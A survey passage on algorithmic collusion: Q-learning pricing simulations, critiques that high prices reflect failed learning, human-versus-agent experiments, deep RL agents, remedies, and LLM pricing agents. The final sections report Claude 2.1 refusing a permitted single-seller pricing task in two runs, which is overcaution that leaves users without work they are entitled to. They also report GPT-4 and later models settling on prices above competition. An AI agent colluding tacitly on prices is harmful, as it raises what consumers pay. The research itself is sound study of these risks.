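An agent's table started with the long-run profit that each price would bring if the rival chose its prices at random. In period $t$ of the training, the agent picked a price at random with probability

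$$\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}$$

Agents experiment for longer when $\beta$ is small. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.15 and $\beta$ was 0.000004, so an agent still chose at random about 2% of the time after a million periods. The agents visited each cell about 20 times through random choices alone.

Because nobody knows which settings a firm would use, Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of $\alpha$ with 100 values of $\beta$ and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. A session ended when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached that point, after 400,000 to several million periods. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the middle of their ranges, it took 850,000 periods, which is about eight years if a period lasts five minutes.

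The average collusion index lay between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination. In the closely studied setting it was 0.85, but the sessions behind that average differed:

- In 28% of sessions both agents settled on the same constant price.
- In 37% they settled on two different constant prices.
- In 24% they alternated between two pairs of prices.
- In 12% they went through a longer cycle, with a slightly lower index of 0.79.

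Calvano and colleagues then checked whether the agents were missing profitable price cuts. They held one agent's final strategy fixed, calculated the best possible reply to it, and compared this with the other agent's actual strategy. In about half of the sessions, each agent was making its best reply to the other along the path that prices followed. On average, an agent's strategy fell short of the best reply by only 0.2% of long-run profit. Sessions in which both agents made their best replies had an index of 0.85, the same as the rest, so the high prices did not depend on large errors.

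Further runs removed the conditions for tacit collusion. Agents without memory ended up close to the competitive price. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, the index dropped to 0.16, barely above the 0.12 that the list of prices alone can produce. The index rose slightly when the discount factor fell further, contrary to theory, and Calvano and colleagues attribute this to a side effect on learning speed. In Waltman and Kaymak's simulations, by contrast, short-sighted and memoryless agents had held back output the most.

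### The forced price cut

The main test for punishment starts after learning has finished. The experimenter forces one agent to charge a lower price for a single period. From the next period on, both agents follow their learned strategies.

Suppose both agents have settled on 1.78, the most common shared price, and the experimenter makes the first agent charge 1.58. In the next period the second agent cuts its price by 13%, to about 1.55. The first agent could now return to 1.78 but also charges about 1.55. Both prices then climb back gradually, and the price war usually ends after five to seven periods.

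Putting these average prices into the demand formula shows why the cut is unprofitable. The first agent's profit rises from 0.322 to about 0.354 in the period of the cut, then falls to about 0.254 in the next. The loss in the first period of the price war is more than twice the gain from the cut, and more losses follow. Over the long run, the agent loses 3–4% of its discounted profit. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

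Small price cuts help to rule out the possibility that prices fall and recover without any punishment, because the system drifts back to its resting point after any disturbance. When the experimenter lowers one agent's price slightly, from 1.78 to 1.74, both agents charge about 1.55 in the next period, whereas a system that merely drifted back would move up from 1.74. The deviating agent also lowers its own price further, although its rival was still charging 1.78 a period earlier, which makes sense only if its table already reflects the rival's response.

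The price war is mild, however, and prices stay above the competitive price of 1.473. The most profitable reply to a rival that charges 1.55 is about 1.51, so the second agent does not sacrifice current profit to hurt the first. The case for calling its response a punishment rests on the size of the price drop and the loss to the agent that cut its price.

Calvano and colleagues never observed a grim trigger, the permanent price war of many textbook models. They argue that random experiments keep producing price cuts during training, so a pair that answered any cut with a permanent price war would soon be stuck at low prices. In 92% of sessions, the final strategies led back to the collusive prices from all 225 possible starting points. Across the different learning settings, harsher punishments were associated with a higher collusion index (correlation 0.76).

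### More sellers, unequal costs and uncertain demand

The worked market is unusually easy to learn because it has two identical sellers and demand never changes. Calvano and colleagues relaxed these conditions one at a time:

| Market | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Two equal sellers, constant demand | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost lowered from 1 to 0.50 | 0.76 |
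| One seller's unit cost lowered from 1 to 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Moderate random changes in demand | 0.80 |
| Larger random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| Identical goods | above 0.77 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| A second seller that enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

In theory, more sellers make collusion harder, but they also make it harder for the agents to learn. With three sellers each agent's Q-table grows to about 50,000 cells, and with four to more than 750,000, so the agents visit each cell far less often. When Calvano and colleagues let three agents experiment for longer, the index rose from 0.64 to nearly 0.75. Part of the drop in the index shown in the table therefore comes from incomplete learning.

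Unequal costs raise the question of how to share the gains. Two sellers maximize their combined profit when the low-cost seller expands and the high-cost seller shrinks, but the high-cost seller could then earn less than it does under competition. The agents settled on prices that favoured the high-cost seller. With unit costs of 1 and 0.25, the ratio of its profit to its competitive profit was 44% higher than the same ratio for its rival. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the index fell because this division reduces joint profit, and that coordination did not seem to become harder.

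In the runs with uncertain demand, the value of the outside option varied at random, and the agents set their prices without knowing it. They could still see each other's prices afterwards, which made price cuts easy to detect. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) removed that information in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*. Their agents chose quantities and saw only the resulting market price, which could be low because a rival had produced more or because demand was weak. The agents learned to start a price war whenever the price fell below a threshold and to return to the old output some periods later.

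Entry and exit disrupted collusion the most. Punishments became mild, a sizable share of price cuts became profitable, and the agents played mutual best replies in fewer than 10% of sessions.

Calvano and colleagues also took agents that had finished learning and paired them with new partners that had been trained too. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so nearly all of the coordination was specific to the original pair. The index then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the time the first round of learning had taken. Firms cannot wait hundreds of thousands of periods in a real market, so they would have to train their agents in a simulation first. An agent trained this way would not collude with a new partner at once, but it might learn to do so fairly quickly.

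### Sellers that take turns

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore had two agents take turns. One changed its price in odd-numbered periods and the other in even-numbered ones, so each price lasted two periods. The goods were identical and cost nothing to make, and a price of 0.5 maximized joint profit. Each agent observed only its rival's current price. There were seven possible prices between 0 and 1, so each agent's Q-table had 49 cells, one for each pairing of its rival's price with its own.

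After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached what Klein counts as a collusive equilibrium, in which each agent made its best reply to the other and profits were above a competitive benchmark. In 241 of these runs, both agents charged exactly 0.5. When one agent was forced to cut its price in those runs, a downward price spiral left that agent worse off, and the price returned to 0.5 after a few periods. The recovery looked gradual when averaged across runs, but in each run the price jumped straight back up.

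The count of 667 should be treated with some caution. Klein's competitive benchmark is a profit of 0.061 per seller, taken from the most competitive price cycle in an earlier theoretical model. Two sellers that always charge one sixth, the lowest possible price above cost, each earn 0.069, which is above the benchmark. Some of the 426 runs that ended in equilibrium below 0.5 may therefore have been nearly competitive. Siegieda (2026) notes that Klein does not systematically report how final prices were distributed across runs.

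When Klein raised the number of available prices to 25, almost no run ended in a pair of best replies. Most ended in an *Edgeworth cycle*, in which the agents undercut each other in small steps until the price was low, one of them raised its price sharply, and the undercutting began again. Researchers have observed the same pattern in gasoline markets. In Klein's runs, the same agent always made the increase, and it earned less while its rival profited from the higher prices. That agent could have done better with another strategy, so the cycle was not an equilibrium, but average prices stayed above the competitive level.

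A short price list thus seems to help agents settle on one collusive price. Calvano and colleagues' agents still reached an index of 0.70 with 100 prices, but they also remembered their own last price. When Klein added this memory, average profit rose moderately, but learning took longer and equilibria became rarer.

### Are the agents more collusive than people?

People also collude tacitly, so high prices among pricing agents do not show that replacing people with agents makes collusion worse. Calvano and colleagues did not compare agents with people directly. They cited a survey of older laboratory experiments in which people often colluded in markets with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four or more, although some newer experiments found more collusion in larger groups. They suspected that adding sellers weakened collusion less among agents than among people.

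Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put agents and people in the same market. In each round, 60 simulated customers buy one unit each from the cheapest seller if its price is at most 4. Sellers tied at the lowest price share the customers. Costs are zero, and prices are whole numbers from 0 to 5. A price of 4 maximizes joint profit, and Werner takes 1 as the competitive price. With two sellers, a shared price of 2 is also an equilibrium, because a seller earns 60 whether it stays at 2 or undercuts to 1.

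The participants, recruited from a German university's subject pool, played three games online. After each round there was a 95% chance of another, which corresponds to the agents' discount factor of 0.95. The games lasted 25, 17 and 11 rounds. Participants faced new opponents in each game and could not communicate. The agents learned by playing one another in a simulation of the same market. For the main comparison, Werner chose the learning settings of the agent that best combined high profit with few mistakes, as a firm might do before deploying an agent.

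| Who sets the prices | Average price, two sellers | Average price, three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, second game | 2.75 | 1.95 |
| People, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Agents only | 3.97 | 2.26 |

These are the lowest prices on offer, which customers pay. Because the number of customers is fixed, the collusion index is the price minus 1, divided by 3. Pairs of agents reached an index of 0.99, and pairs of people reached 0.61 in their last game. The difference was statistically significant in all three games, and it remained in an extra experiment in which people played six games.

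With three sellers, the gap between agents' and people's prices disappeared as people gained experience. Agents charged significantly more than people in the first two games but not in the third, and people who played six games also charged about as much as the agents from the third game onward. The three-person markets had only seven independent groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

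A third seller lowered the agents' prices by 1.72 and the prices of experienced people by only 0.44. Calvano and colleagues suspected the opposite. But unlike in their market, the goods in Werner's are identical and the cheapest seller wins every customer, so a third seller makes undercutting much more tempting.

The strategy that the most successful agents learned, a variant of *win-stay, lose-shift*, shows why. An agent that follows it charges 4 if all sellers charged 4 in the last round, or if all charged 1. Otherwise it charges 1. A price cut is therefore followed by one round at the competitive price, and then all sellers return to 4.

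With two sellers, a single round of punishment is enough to deter a price cut. Each seller earns 120 per round at a shared price of 4. Undercutting to 3 earns 180, but only 30 in the next round, so the seller gains 60 and then loses 90. With three sellers, each earns 80 at the shared price. Undercutting still earns 180, followed by 20 in the next round, so the seller gains 100 and then loses 60. Three sellers therefore need price wars longer than one round to sustain a price of 4.

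Longer price wars are harder to learn. All 100 of the best two-seller agents had learned the same win-stay, lose-shift rule. Of the 100 best three-seller agents, 53 had learned longer punishments, most of which followed a price sequence that no other agent in the group used. Across all the learning settings Werner tried, 53% of strategies in three-seller markets charged the competitive price in every situation.

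These findings also suggest that agents could collude without having trained together. Two firms that each picked one of the best two-seller agents would be using the same rule, so their agents could collude from the first round. Both firms would have to train their agents on a simulation that matches the real market and select them by a criterion like Werner's. Three firms would be much less likely to pick compatible agents.

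### Markets with both people and agents

Werner also let people compete against the best agent, with its learning switched off. Participants knew which sellers used an agent. Its profits went to another participant who made no decisions, so people had no less reason to be considerate toward it than toward a human seller. The average price over all three games depended on how many sellers used an agent:

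| Agents in the market | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | – |
| Three sellers | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

In two-seller markets, replacing one human seller with an agent made no significant difference to prices, which rose sharply only when both sellers used agents. In three-seller markets, a single agent seems to have lowered prices, although the difference from all-human markets was only marginally significant. The first of three firms to adopt an agent could therefore lose money by doing so.

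Markets differed widely around these averages because people responded to the agent in different ways. Werner estimated which strategies participants were using by the third game. Against one agent, about 61% kept charging 4, 10% always charged 1, and 29% exploited the agent. This last group charged 3 whenever the agent was about to charge 4, took all the customers, matched its price of 1 in the next round, and then repeated the cycle.

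Against one agent, this trick earns a person 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, which is less than the 120 from staying at 4. Against two agents, it earns 180 and 20, an average of 100, which is more than the 80 from staying at 4. Even so, only 29% of people used it against two agents, while 48% kept charging 4 and 22% always charged 1.

Two people facing one agent must coordinate without talking, because the agent returns to a price of 4 only if all three sellers charged the same price, either 4 or 1, in the previous round. Most pairs failed, and prices in these markets stayed close to the competitive level.

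This last result depends on the agent's rule. *Hybrid Collusion* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) studied a simpler three-seller market in which one seller used a fixed *tit-for-tat* program, which responds in kind to its rivals' last choices. According to Werner, these markets were more collusive than those with three people. It made no difference whether the participants knew they were playing against a program. Werner also tested agents that punished price cuts for longer and that nobody could exploit. When two of these agents faced one person, prices were lower than with the simpler rule, perhaps because participants found the complicated responses hard to understand.

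### People and agents in other games

Other experiments give less support to the view that Q-learning agents collude more than people. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), which Werner co-wrote, compares the two in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is a pricing game reduced to two choices, a high price (cooperate) and a low price (defect). The researchers varied the players' patience and the reward for cooperating across 12 versions of the game. They combined data from new laboratory sessions, which had 240 participants, with data from earlier experiments.

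When the agents used the learning settings of Calvano and colleagues, people cooperated more than the agents in all 12 versions, and significantly more in eight. The agents cooperated at most 60% of the time, whereas people reached about 90% in the most favourable games. The gap was widest where cooperation was possible but risky. In one such game, people cooperated in about 60% of rounds and agents in fewer than 1%.

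When the agents experimented long enough to visit each cell about 1,000 times through random choices, those that remembered one round overtook people's cooperation rate in two games, by two to four percentage points. Both games had a discount factor of 0.95 and a fairly high reward for cooperation. In many of the other games, longer experimentation made the agents less cooperative.

This helps to explain why Werner found such collusive agents. Werner's discount factor was also 0.95, and the chosen two-seller agents experimented for far longer. By Calvano and colleagues' formula, they reached each cell at random about 100,000 times, compared with 20 times in that paper's main simulations. After 100 million periods, they were still choosing 37% of their prices at random. A firm could train agents for this long only in a simulation.

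People and agents also cooperated in different ways. Kasberger and colleagues found that people mostly used tit-for-tat or a grim trigger. Agents that trained with a single partner often learned either win-stay, lose-shift or a rule that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two agents with this second rule alternate between cooperating and defecting. When agents trained with many different partners, that rule disappeared and the grim trigger became common.

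Klein reports that Q-learning agents did no better than the people in an earlier laboratory experiment with the same kind of market, in which sellers take turns setting prices.

People may also need more time to learn to collude than most experiments give them. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) had participants choose quantities without knowing how profits depended on them. After every period, each participant saw what all the sellers had produced and earned. Within 50 periods the markets were highly competitive, as earlier and shorter experiments had found. After about 100 periods, output began to fall. By the end of 1,200 periods, markets with two sellers were close to full collusion, and those with three were often approaching it. The participants in Werner's main experiment played only 53 rounds in total, so their limited practice may explain some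 of the gap between pairs of agents and pairs of people.

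## Whether simulated high prices are collusion or failed learning

Critics of the Q-learning simulations argue that many of the agents kept prices high because they had failed to find profitable price cuts, not because they had learned to collude. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), the most detailed criticism, adds that such collusion would be useless to a firm because it arrives too late to matter and requires rivals to run the same algorithm with the same settings from the same moment.

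### A market with only two prices

An agent with 15 prices has far too many possible strategies for anyone to list. Den Boer and colleagues therefore allowed only two prices, the competitive price of 1.473 and the joint-profit price of 1.925. An agent that remembers the last pair of prices then has 16 possible strategies, and two agents have 256 combinations. In only three of these is each agent making its best reply to the other:

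- Both always charge the low price.
- Both use the grim trigger.
- Both use win-stay, lose-shift, charging the high price if their last prices matched and the low price otherwise.

Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both punish price cuts, so they count as collusive. But punishment achieves little while a rival still picks many of its prices at random. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once the agents choose at random less than 29% of the time, a level the simulation took 12,308 periods to reach. Even then, both agents had to try the high price by chance in the same period, often more than once, before it had the higher value in their tables. This happened less often as the agents experimented less.

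Of 1,000 runs, 41% ended with the win-stay, lose-shift strategy, 2% with the grim trigger and 4% with both agents always charging the low price. The other 53% did not end in an equilibrium. Yet both agents charged the high price about 75% of the time, so much of the high pricing came from pairs in which at least one agent could have earned more by changing its strategy.

These figures weaken the original claim less than they seem to. Calvano and colleagues had found mutual best replies in about half of their sessions, and two agents can both be making best replies at high prices only if something deters them from cutting prices. Both groups thus report collusion in about half of their runs, but they disagree about whether that is enough to say that the agents systematically learn to collude.

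Den Boer and colleagues also show that two agents can pass the forced price-cut test without colluding. Suppose sellers A and B both charge the low price only after A has undercut B. If an experimenter forces A to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A earns 0.368 and then 0.223, a total of 0.591, whereas two periods at the high price would have brought 0.675, so the price cut looks punished. But A never responds when B cuts its price, so B could undercut A in every period and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338. Forcing B to cut its price as well would reveal that A doesn't respond.

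### Profits that arrive too late

With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of a firm's total discounted profit. Calvano and colleagues' agents took at least 400,000 periods to settle. They chose prices at random in more than 164 of the first 165, so their early profit depended almost entirely on the list of available prices. Random choices from the original list give a collusion index of 0.50, but den Boer and colleagues calculated that random choices from a list centred on the competitive price earn less than competition does.

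This argument depends on taking the discount factor of 0.95 literally. If a period lasts five minutes, 165 periods pass in less than 14 hours, but firms also care about next week's profits. Frick notes that even a factor of 0.99 per half hour implies a yearly discount factor of about $10^{-77}$. A realistic factor for such short periods would be very close to 1.

Den Boer and colleagues tried higher discount factors. In the two-price market, the share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as the factor approached 1. They suggest that the entries in the agents' tables become so large that the agents stop experimenting before the tables are accurate. A steady profit of 0.3375 is worth 6.75 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 3,375 at 0.9999. With the original 15 prices, however, the index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90.

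The wait of several years in calendar time is a stronger objection, because no discount factor shortens it. The agents also charge random prices for much of that time.

### Rivals with the same software

A firm cannot count on its rival to choose Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues paired a Q-learning agent with Exp3, a standard no-regret method that picks prices at random but favours those that have earned more. They measured each seller's discounted profit over the whole run on the scale of the collusion index. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the results were:

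| Own algorithm | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

Exp3 earns more than Q-learning whichever algorithm the rival uses, so neither firm has a reason to choose Q-learning. But the comparison covers only about 84,500 periods, and at the end the Q-learning agent was still choosing at random about 71% of the time. The comparison therefore shows that Q-learning is an expensive way to learn in a live market, but not how a fully trained agent would perform.

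The original agents also started learning at the same time, with the same settings and the same list of prices. Their designers had built that list, and the starting values in the tables, from a demand formula that the firms supposedly did not know. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that so much synchronization suggests firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. However, firms that rent the same vendor's software could end up with matching settings without talking to each other.

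Defenders can answer many of these objections by training the agents in a simulation first, as Werner did. Den Boer and colleagues reply that only real customers can reveal demand, so a firm cannot learn it offline. That overstates the difficulty for an established firm, which can build a rough simulation from years of sales records. A rival whose algorithm is unknown is much harder to simulate.

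Den Boer and colleagues think algorithmic collusion is possible. Two of them had already helped build algorithms that learn to collude. They expect a practical colluding algorithm to need three parts: one that finds a collusive price, one that competes well, and one that determines which of the two earns more against the current rival.

### Price cuts that the agents never learn to make

Prices can stay high because an agent's estimate of what a cut would earn is out of date. In the two-price market, agents that have no memory and care only about current profit cannot use threats to keep prices high. Suppose each agent last tried the low price when its rival was also charging it, and recorded a profit of 0.223. Both now charge the high price and earn 0.338. An agent that cut its price alone would earn 0.368, but each agent's estimate for the low price is still 0.223, so neither cuts.

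Random experiments would gradually correct the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.15, one trial raises it from 0.223 to 0.245. Raising it above 0.338 takes ten trials against a rival that stays at the high price. An agent that has almost stopped experimenting may never run that many. According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin argued in 2020 that too little exploration was one cause of what they called "seemingly collusive outcomes".

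Asker, Fershtman and Pakes let agents learn about prices they had not charged. If the agent in the example calculated what the low price would have earned against its rival's actual price, it would correct its error without having to cut its price first, and would begin to undercut after about ten periods. According to den Boer and colleagues, Asker and co-authors found that agents that learn this way reach competitive prices. Pai and colleagues report that Asker and co-authors also found that agents learning only from the price they charged can end up with high prices even where collusion is not feasible.

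The remedy requires a model of demand, which many firms lack. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) notes that in the work of Asker and co-authors, pricing also changed from collusive to competitive when the agents' experiments favoured low prices.

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) describes an odder case, in which an agent punishes itself. The Q-learning agents saw only their own last price, so they could not respond to a rival, yet their prices ended up closer to the price that maximizes joint profit than to the competitive price. When Courthoud forced one agent to cut its price, the rival carried on as before, but the agent that had cut lowered its price even further and lost money before returning to the high price.

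This agent would have earned more by staying at the first, moderate cut. It could have discovered this only by experimenting in two consecutive periods, which almost never happens late in training. The agent therefore learns that cutting its price is unprofitable, but only because it follows the cut with a bad move.

### Price experiments that move together

In Wu and Zeevi's model, sellers that ignore their rivals overprice if their price experiments are correlated. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, showed that this correlation can arise by itself.

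Their two sellers have no costs. Scaled up by 1,000, each seller's demand is $480-900p_i+600p_j$, where $p_i$ is its own price and $p_j$ its rival's. The competitive price is 0.40 and the joint-profit price is 0.80. Suppose both charge 0.40 and one of them tests a price of 0.50:

| | Both charge 0.40 | One tests 0.50 alone | Both test 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of the testing seller | 360 | 270 | 330 |
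| Its profit | 144 | 135 | 165 |

Neither seller records the other's price. When their price tests coincide, each concludes that raising its price by 0.10 reduces its sales by 30, when the true reduction is 90.

The best price under this mistaken belief is 0.80, where each seller earns 192. Either seller could earn 256, a third more, by cutting its price to 0.53 while the other stayed at 0.80, and no threat deters it from doing so. Neither learns this because neither tests a lower price while the other's price stays the same.

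The sellers' tests coincide because their algorithm contains almost no randomness. It adds a bonus to each price's average profit, with larger bonuses for prices it has rarely tried, and charges the price with the highest total. Two copies that see nearly the same profits will make nearly the same choices. Hansen and colleagues prove that, with two prices and no random variation in profits, both sellers charge the same price in every period from the third onward, and the share of periods at the low price shrinks to zero.

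In simulations with 91 prices, large random variation in profits removed the link, and prices settled at the competitive level. With little variation, prices rose as high as the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit. When the sellers instead chose 1% of their prices at random, prices were competitive at every level of variation.

Hansen and colleagues also examined prices for 830 products on Amazon. Where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, the two leading sellers charged significantly more relative to other sellers than they did elsewhere. This fits the theory, but the data did not show which algorithms the sellers used or what their costs were.

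*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) studies Q-learning sellers that update their prices at different times. This made it harder for sellers without memory to settle on high prices together. The paper suggests adding random delays to price updates and warns that collusion is more likely when an algorithm can observe and respond to a rival's latest price change.

### Deep and policy-gradient agents

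If high prices came from a general ability to find profitable cooperation, better learning algorithms should collude at least as well as Q-learning. The results so far are mixed. Many studies use *deep Q-networks*, which replace the Q-learning table with a neural network. Others use policy-gradient methods such as PPO. All the results in this table come from markets with two sellers and the same form of demand:

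| Study | Algorithm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | PPO | Close to the competitive price |
| Frick | PPO | Index above 0.80, without punishment |
| Deng and colleagues | Deep Q-network | Close to the competitive price |
| Han | Deep Q-network, trained on random past periods | Close to the competitive price |
| Han | Deep Q-network, trained on the latest periods | Above the competitive price, but below classic Q-learning |
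| Frick | Soft actor-critic | Average index of about 0.30, with punishment in some runs |

The two PPO results contradict each other. Frick's agents chose from a continuous range of prices and reached the high index after about 5,000 periods. Deng and colleagues' agents chose from 15 prices and trained for 100,000 periods. If an agent keeps its price high regardless of what its rivals charge, they have a reason to undercut it, so the high prices in Frick's study may have been temporary.

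Han (2021), in *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay*, isolated one cause of such differences. A deep Q-network stores past periods and usually trains on a random sample of them. Han found that random sampling removes the local trends that help two agents' prices drift upward together. When a change of a few lines of code made the agents train only on periods in which they had earned no more than their rival, prices rose from the competitive level to well above it, although no punishment scheme appeared.

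*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) reports that Hettich found deep Q-networks reached high prices faster than tabular Q-learning did. Pai and colleagues add that the extra profit essentially disappeared with ten firms, and that Hettich did not check whether price cuts were unprofitable.

Frick's *soft actor-critic* agents provide the best evidence that a modern algorithm can learn real punishments. This policy-gradient method also learns how much to experiment in each situation. In 100 runs, the agents took about 50,000 periods to reach their final prices, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning. If each period lasted an hour, 50,000 periods would still take nearly six years.

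The evidence for punishment is fairly thin. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of Frick's tests, but that share had been 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and a cut could gain little. The average index of 0.30 is also below the 0.50 that random choices from the original price list would produce. However, most of the profitable cuts gained at most about 1%, so the agents were not making large mistakes.

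### Unequal agents and new rivals

Most simulations give both sellers identical agents. When Deng and colleagues gave two Q-learning agents different learning rates, the faster learner charged less and usually earned more. The gap was wide at rates of 0.5 and 0.01 but small at 0.5 and 0.1. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) varied how quickly the agents stopped experimenting. The agent that experimented longer could exploit a rival that had already stopped, so the two rarely both earned high profits.

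Mixing algorithms can raise or lower prices. Deng and colleagues found that pairing PPO with a deep Q-network made high prices less likely, and that both methods quickly outperformed Q-learning agents trained in advance. But Han's deep Q-network, which priced competitively against a copy of itself, charged more against a classic Q-learning agent. Han asks whether its owner would then be responsible for the high price.

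Agents trained together also do badly against rivals they did not train with, as Calvano and colleagues had already found when they changed the agents' partners. Bichler and colleagues describe a study by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn in which collusion broke down when agents moved from the training environment to the market. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) sets a more realistic task, in which pretrained agents have only a limited number of interactions to adapt to rivals and costs that may differ from those in training.

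More adaptable agents might pass such a test. Grondin and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on 4,000 past observations of an established rival and a smaller, constantly updated set of new ones. The network adapted quickly, even when the rival suddenly dropped its price to just above the competitive level. It exploited the rival when its goal was its own profit. It reached a collusive outcome when its goal also gave weight to the rival's market share, but a firm that gives its software such a goal has itself chosen to collude.

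### Law, remedies and the tests that separate the causes

Customers pay the same high price whether a threat or an error keeps it there, but the cause affects what a court or regulator can do. Competition law relies heavily on overt communication between firms, as *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) points out, and independent learning agents don't communicate overtly. If den Boer and colleagues are right that collusion requires matched software and starting dates, investigators can look for the human agreement that matched them, but there is no such agreement to find if agents can learn threats independently.

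Firms may not correct a learning error that keeps prices high. Even if the error costs a firm some profit, a firm that still earns more than the competitive profit has little reason to suspect a mistake. Hansen and colleagues note that firms may jointly benefit from using models that ignore their rivals.

Remedies also depend on the cause. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes a method that targets the threat of punishment, so it would not help when high prices come from correlated experiments. Random delays and independent experiments would address the correlation, but patient agents could still learn to punish price cuts. A ban on using rivals' past prices, which the economist Joseph Harrington has discussed for simple markets like these, would remove ordinary punishment, but it would not have stopped Courthoud's agents or those of Hansen and colleagues,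 which never used rivals' prices.

Another test for collusion is to force one seller to raise its price instead of cutting it. A colluding seller has no reason to punish a rival for charging more, but Pai and colleagues report that Epivent and Lambin found Q-learning agents doing so in Calvano and colleagues' market, and Grondin and colleagues saw the same response. This suggests that part of the apparent punishment after a forced cut is a general reaction to unfamiliar prices.

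Courthoud proposes retraining one agent while its rival's strategy stays fixed. In simulations, the retrained agent learned to exploit a rival that had been charging high prices, but gained nothing against one that always charged the competitive price. Forcing real firms to retrain their software would be impractical, so Courthoud also tested a version that uses only one firm's past data. In that version, the agent again moved toward lower prices when the rival's price was high, although the profit gains were noisy.

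Courthoud treats a gain from retraining as a sign of collusion. Under the stricter definition, a gain is evidence against collusion, because in a true collusive equilibrium each seller is already making its best reply and cannot gain by changing. The test is good at detecting high prices that a better algorithm could undercut, but it would miss the most stable collusion, so high prices with no gain from retraining would be more worrying.

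Few studies have run enough of these checks to tell whether high prices came from collusion or failed learning. Of the nine peer-reviewed studies that Pai and colleagues compare, six forced a seller to change its price, and fewer than six established that cutting the price was unprofitable. They conclude that only Q-learning agents with a short memory have shown credible punishment, and that even this evidence is fragile.

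## Experiments with language models as pricing agents

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents needed about 850,000 periods to settle on their prices, while language models given a page of instructions can settle within a few dozen. Fish and colleagues first showed this in 2024 with GPT-4. Later experiments changed the model, its instructions and the data it receives, and any of these could determine whether prices were high or nearly competitive.

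### How a language model runs a shop

In Fish and colleagues' design, the model reads its instructions, the recent results, and the plans and insights it noted in the previous period. It then explains its reasoning before it sets a price. The instructions don't include the demand formula or the fact that the rival is also a computer program. The two sellers can communicate only through their prices.

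In a test with a single seller, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all 12 runs when it could read its earlier notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the software deleted those notes after every period.

Because language models are already trained on general text, they don't need the long trial and error of Q-learning, but some early models still failed at pricing. In late 2023 and early 2024, Fish and colleagues gave five models the single-seller task, with three runs each. GPT-4 succeeded every time and earned nearly the maximum profit within 100 periods. The other four never settled on the right price. One of them, Claude 2.1, refused to continue in two of its runs because its advice might "take advantage of consumers". All five are now obsolete, but these results are why the main experiment used GPT-4.

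### Two wordings, two price levels

In the main experiment, Fish and colleagues placed two GPT-4 agents in the worked market for 300 periods. They compared two versions of the agents' instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both versions made the user's long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The first also warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

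Both versions led to prices above the competitive level of 1.473. Over the last 50 periods, agents with the second version charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive price and the joint-profit price of 1.925. Agents with the first version charged significantly more, sometimes above the joint-profit price, and their profits were close to the maximum. The second version gave its agents no new knowledge, since agents with the first version also answered, when asked, that a product sells more at a lower price.

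These results held under random changes in demand and a difference in quality between the two products. Wording also affected profits in auctions where two bidders valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Bidders reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while those reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%.

The wording affected prices in the same direction in at least one other model, but the price level differed. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 before testing remedies. The first version again produced significantly higher prices than the second, and 76% of its runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the joint-profit price. With the second version, the average price was slightly below the competitive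 level.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit per seller was 0.272, which gives a collusion index of 0.43. The index would have been 0.89 if both sellers had charged 1.79 in every period, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs or between the two sellers.

When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not, so a shop owner could not have learned any of this by asking it.

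### Are price wars the reason?

The agents' notes suggest that they may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues split the notes from the main experiment into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Using a measure of similarity in meaning, they classified 221 of these as being about avoiding one. Agents given the first version of the instructions wrote 60% of those 221 sentences.

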